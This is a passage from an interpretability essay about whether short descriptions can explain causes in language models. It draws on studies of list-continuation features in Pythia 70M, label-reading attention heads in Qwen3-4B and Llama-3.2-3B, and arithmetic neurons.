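A cause with many parts can have a short description, which the sceptic's argument overlooks. Specifying an arbitrary 200 of a network's 10,000 components takes about 1,400 bits, or seven for each component chosen. If one rule picks out the same 200, stating the rule is enough. An imperfect rule also helps. If it picks out those 200 and 20 others, identifying the 20 to exclude takes only about 93 more bits.

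A short description is not evidence of causation, because a variable can help describe an effect without helping to produce it. Mueller raises this objection to a theory that defines a cause as whatever shortens the description of its effect. An experimenter still has to intervene on the components that the rule picks out to test whether they caused the output.

A short explanation can also leave out real causes. Mueller studied a feature that helps the small model Pythia 70M continue numbered lists. Among the feature's inputs, he found features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences, but also some for a citation format common in the test data. He suggests giving priority to the features that most shorten the description of the mechanism, a criterion that here favours number lists over citations.

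### The reader heads

Gao and Gao's ninety or so reader heads show how a large group can have a short description, since they all retrieve labels by class. One formula predicts how much attention a head pays to the matching labels from the number of matching labels and the total number of labels. With constants fitted to each head, the prediction was within 0.1 of the measured share of attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. The same constants worked fairly well on prompts with only one label per class, but failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The formula therefore briefly describes what the heads have in common, but only for prompts of a given length, and each head still needs its own constants.

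The readers' behavior also depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. The model retrieved the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class and 96 percent of the time with six. When no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first position in the prompt and retrieve little. Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream that signals repetition, and adding it on prompts without repeated labels raised the margin. A quarter to a third of that effect passed through the queries of twenty readers.

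These findings support explaining one answer without naming individual heads. The model answered "foo" because a label had repeated, the new sentence was pleasant, and the heads that retrieve labels by class outweighed those that suppress the most recent label. Experiments support each part of this explanation, but it is incomplete because the readers are not fully interchangeable and it omits whatever distinguishes them.

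In Qwen3-4B, the explanation can also go back one step, to two heads that carry 40 percent of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. About 64 percent of what they write lies along the directions that the later reader heads use to match classes, compared with 4 percent for random directions. When Gao and Gao held the attention queries in layers 24–35 at their original values, 93 percent of the two heads' effect disappeared. An output can therefore depend on dozens of weak heads whose shared cause involves far fewer heads. The other two models lack this smaller cause because they spread the same step over many heads.

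### Arithmetic

The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found are harder to summarize. Several rules support 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Each rule describes a group of neurons in a few words, so the explanation doesn't need a separate entry for every neuron. But the rules depend on different properties of the calculation, and no single condition replaces them all. An explanation has to list the rules that applied, so it gets longer as more rules apply.

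Raising the score of 158 is the only thing these neurons clearly share. The explanation "the neurons that raised the score of 158 outweighed those that raised the scores of other numbers" is short and true, but with the number changed it would fit any answer, including a wrong one. The explanation of the labelling task is more informative because it would not fit if the model had answered "bar".

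Even the list of rules would be incomplete, because nearly 300 of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operation matched no rule. Most of the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three formats also did not keep exactly the same classification, so a list that explains a bare sum may need to change when the same calculation appears in Python code.
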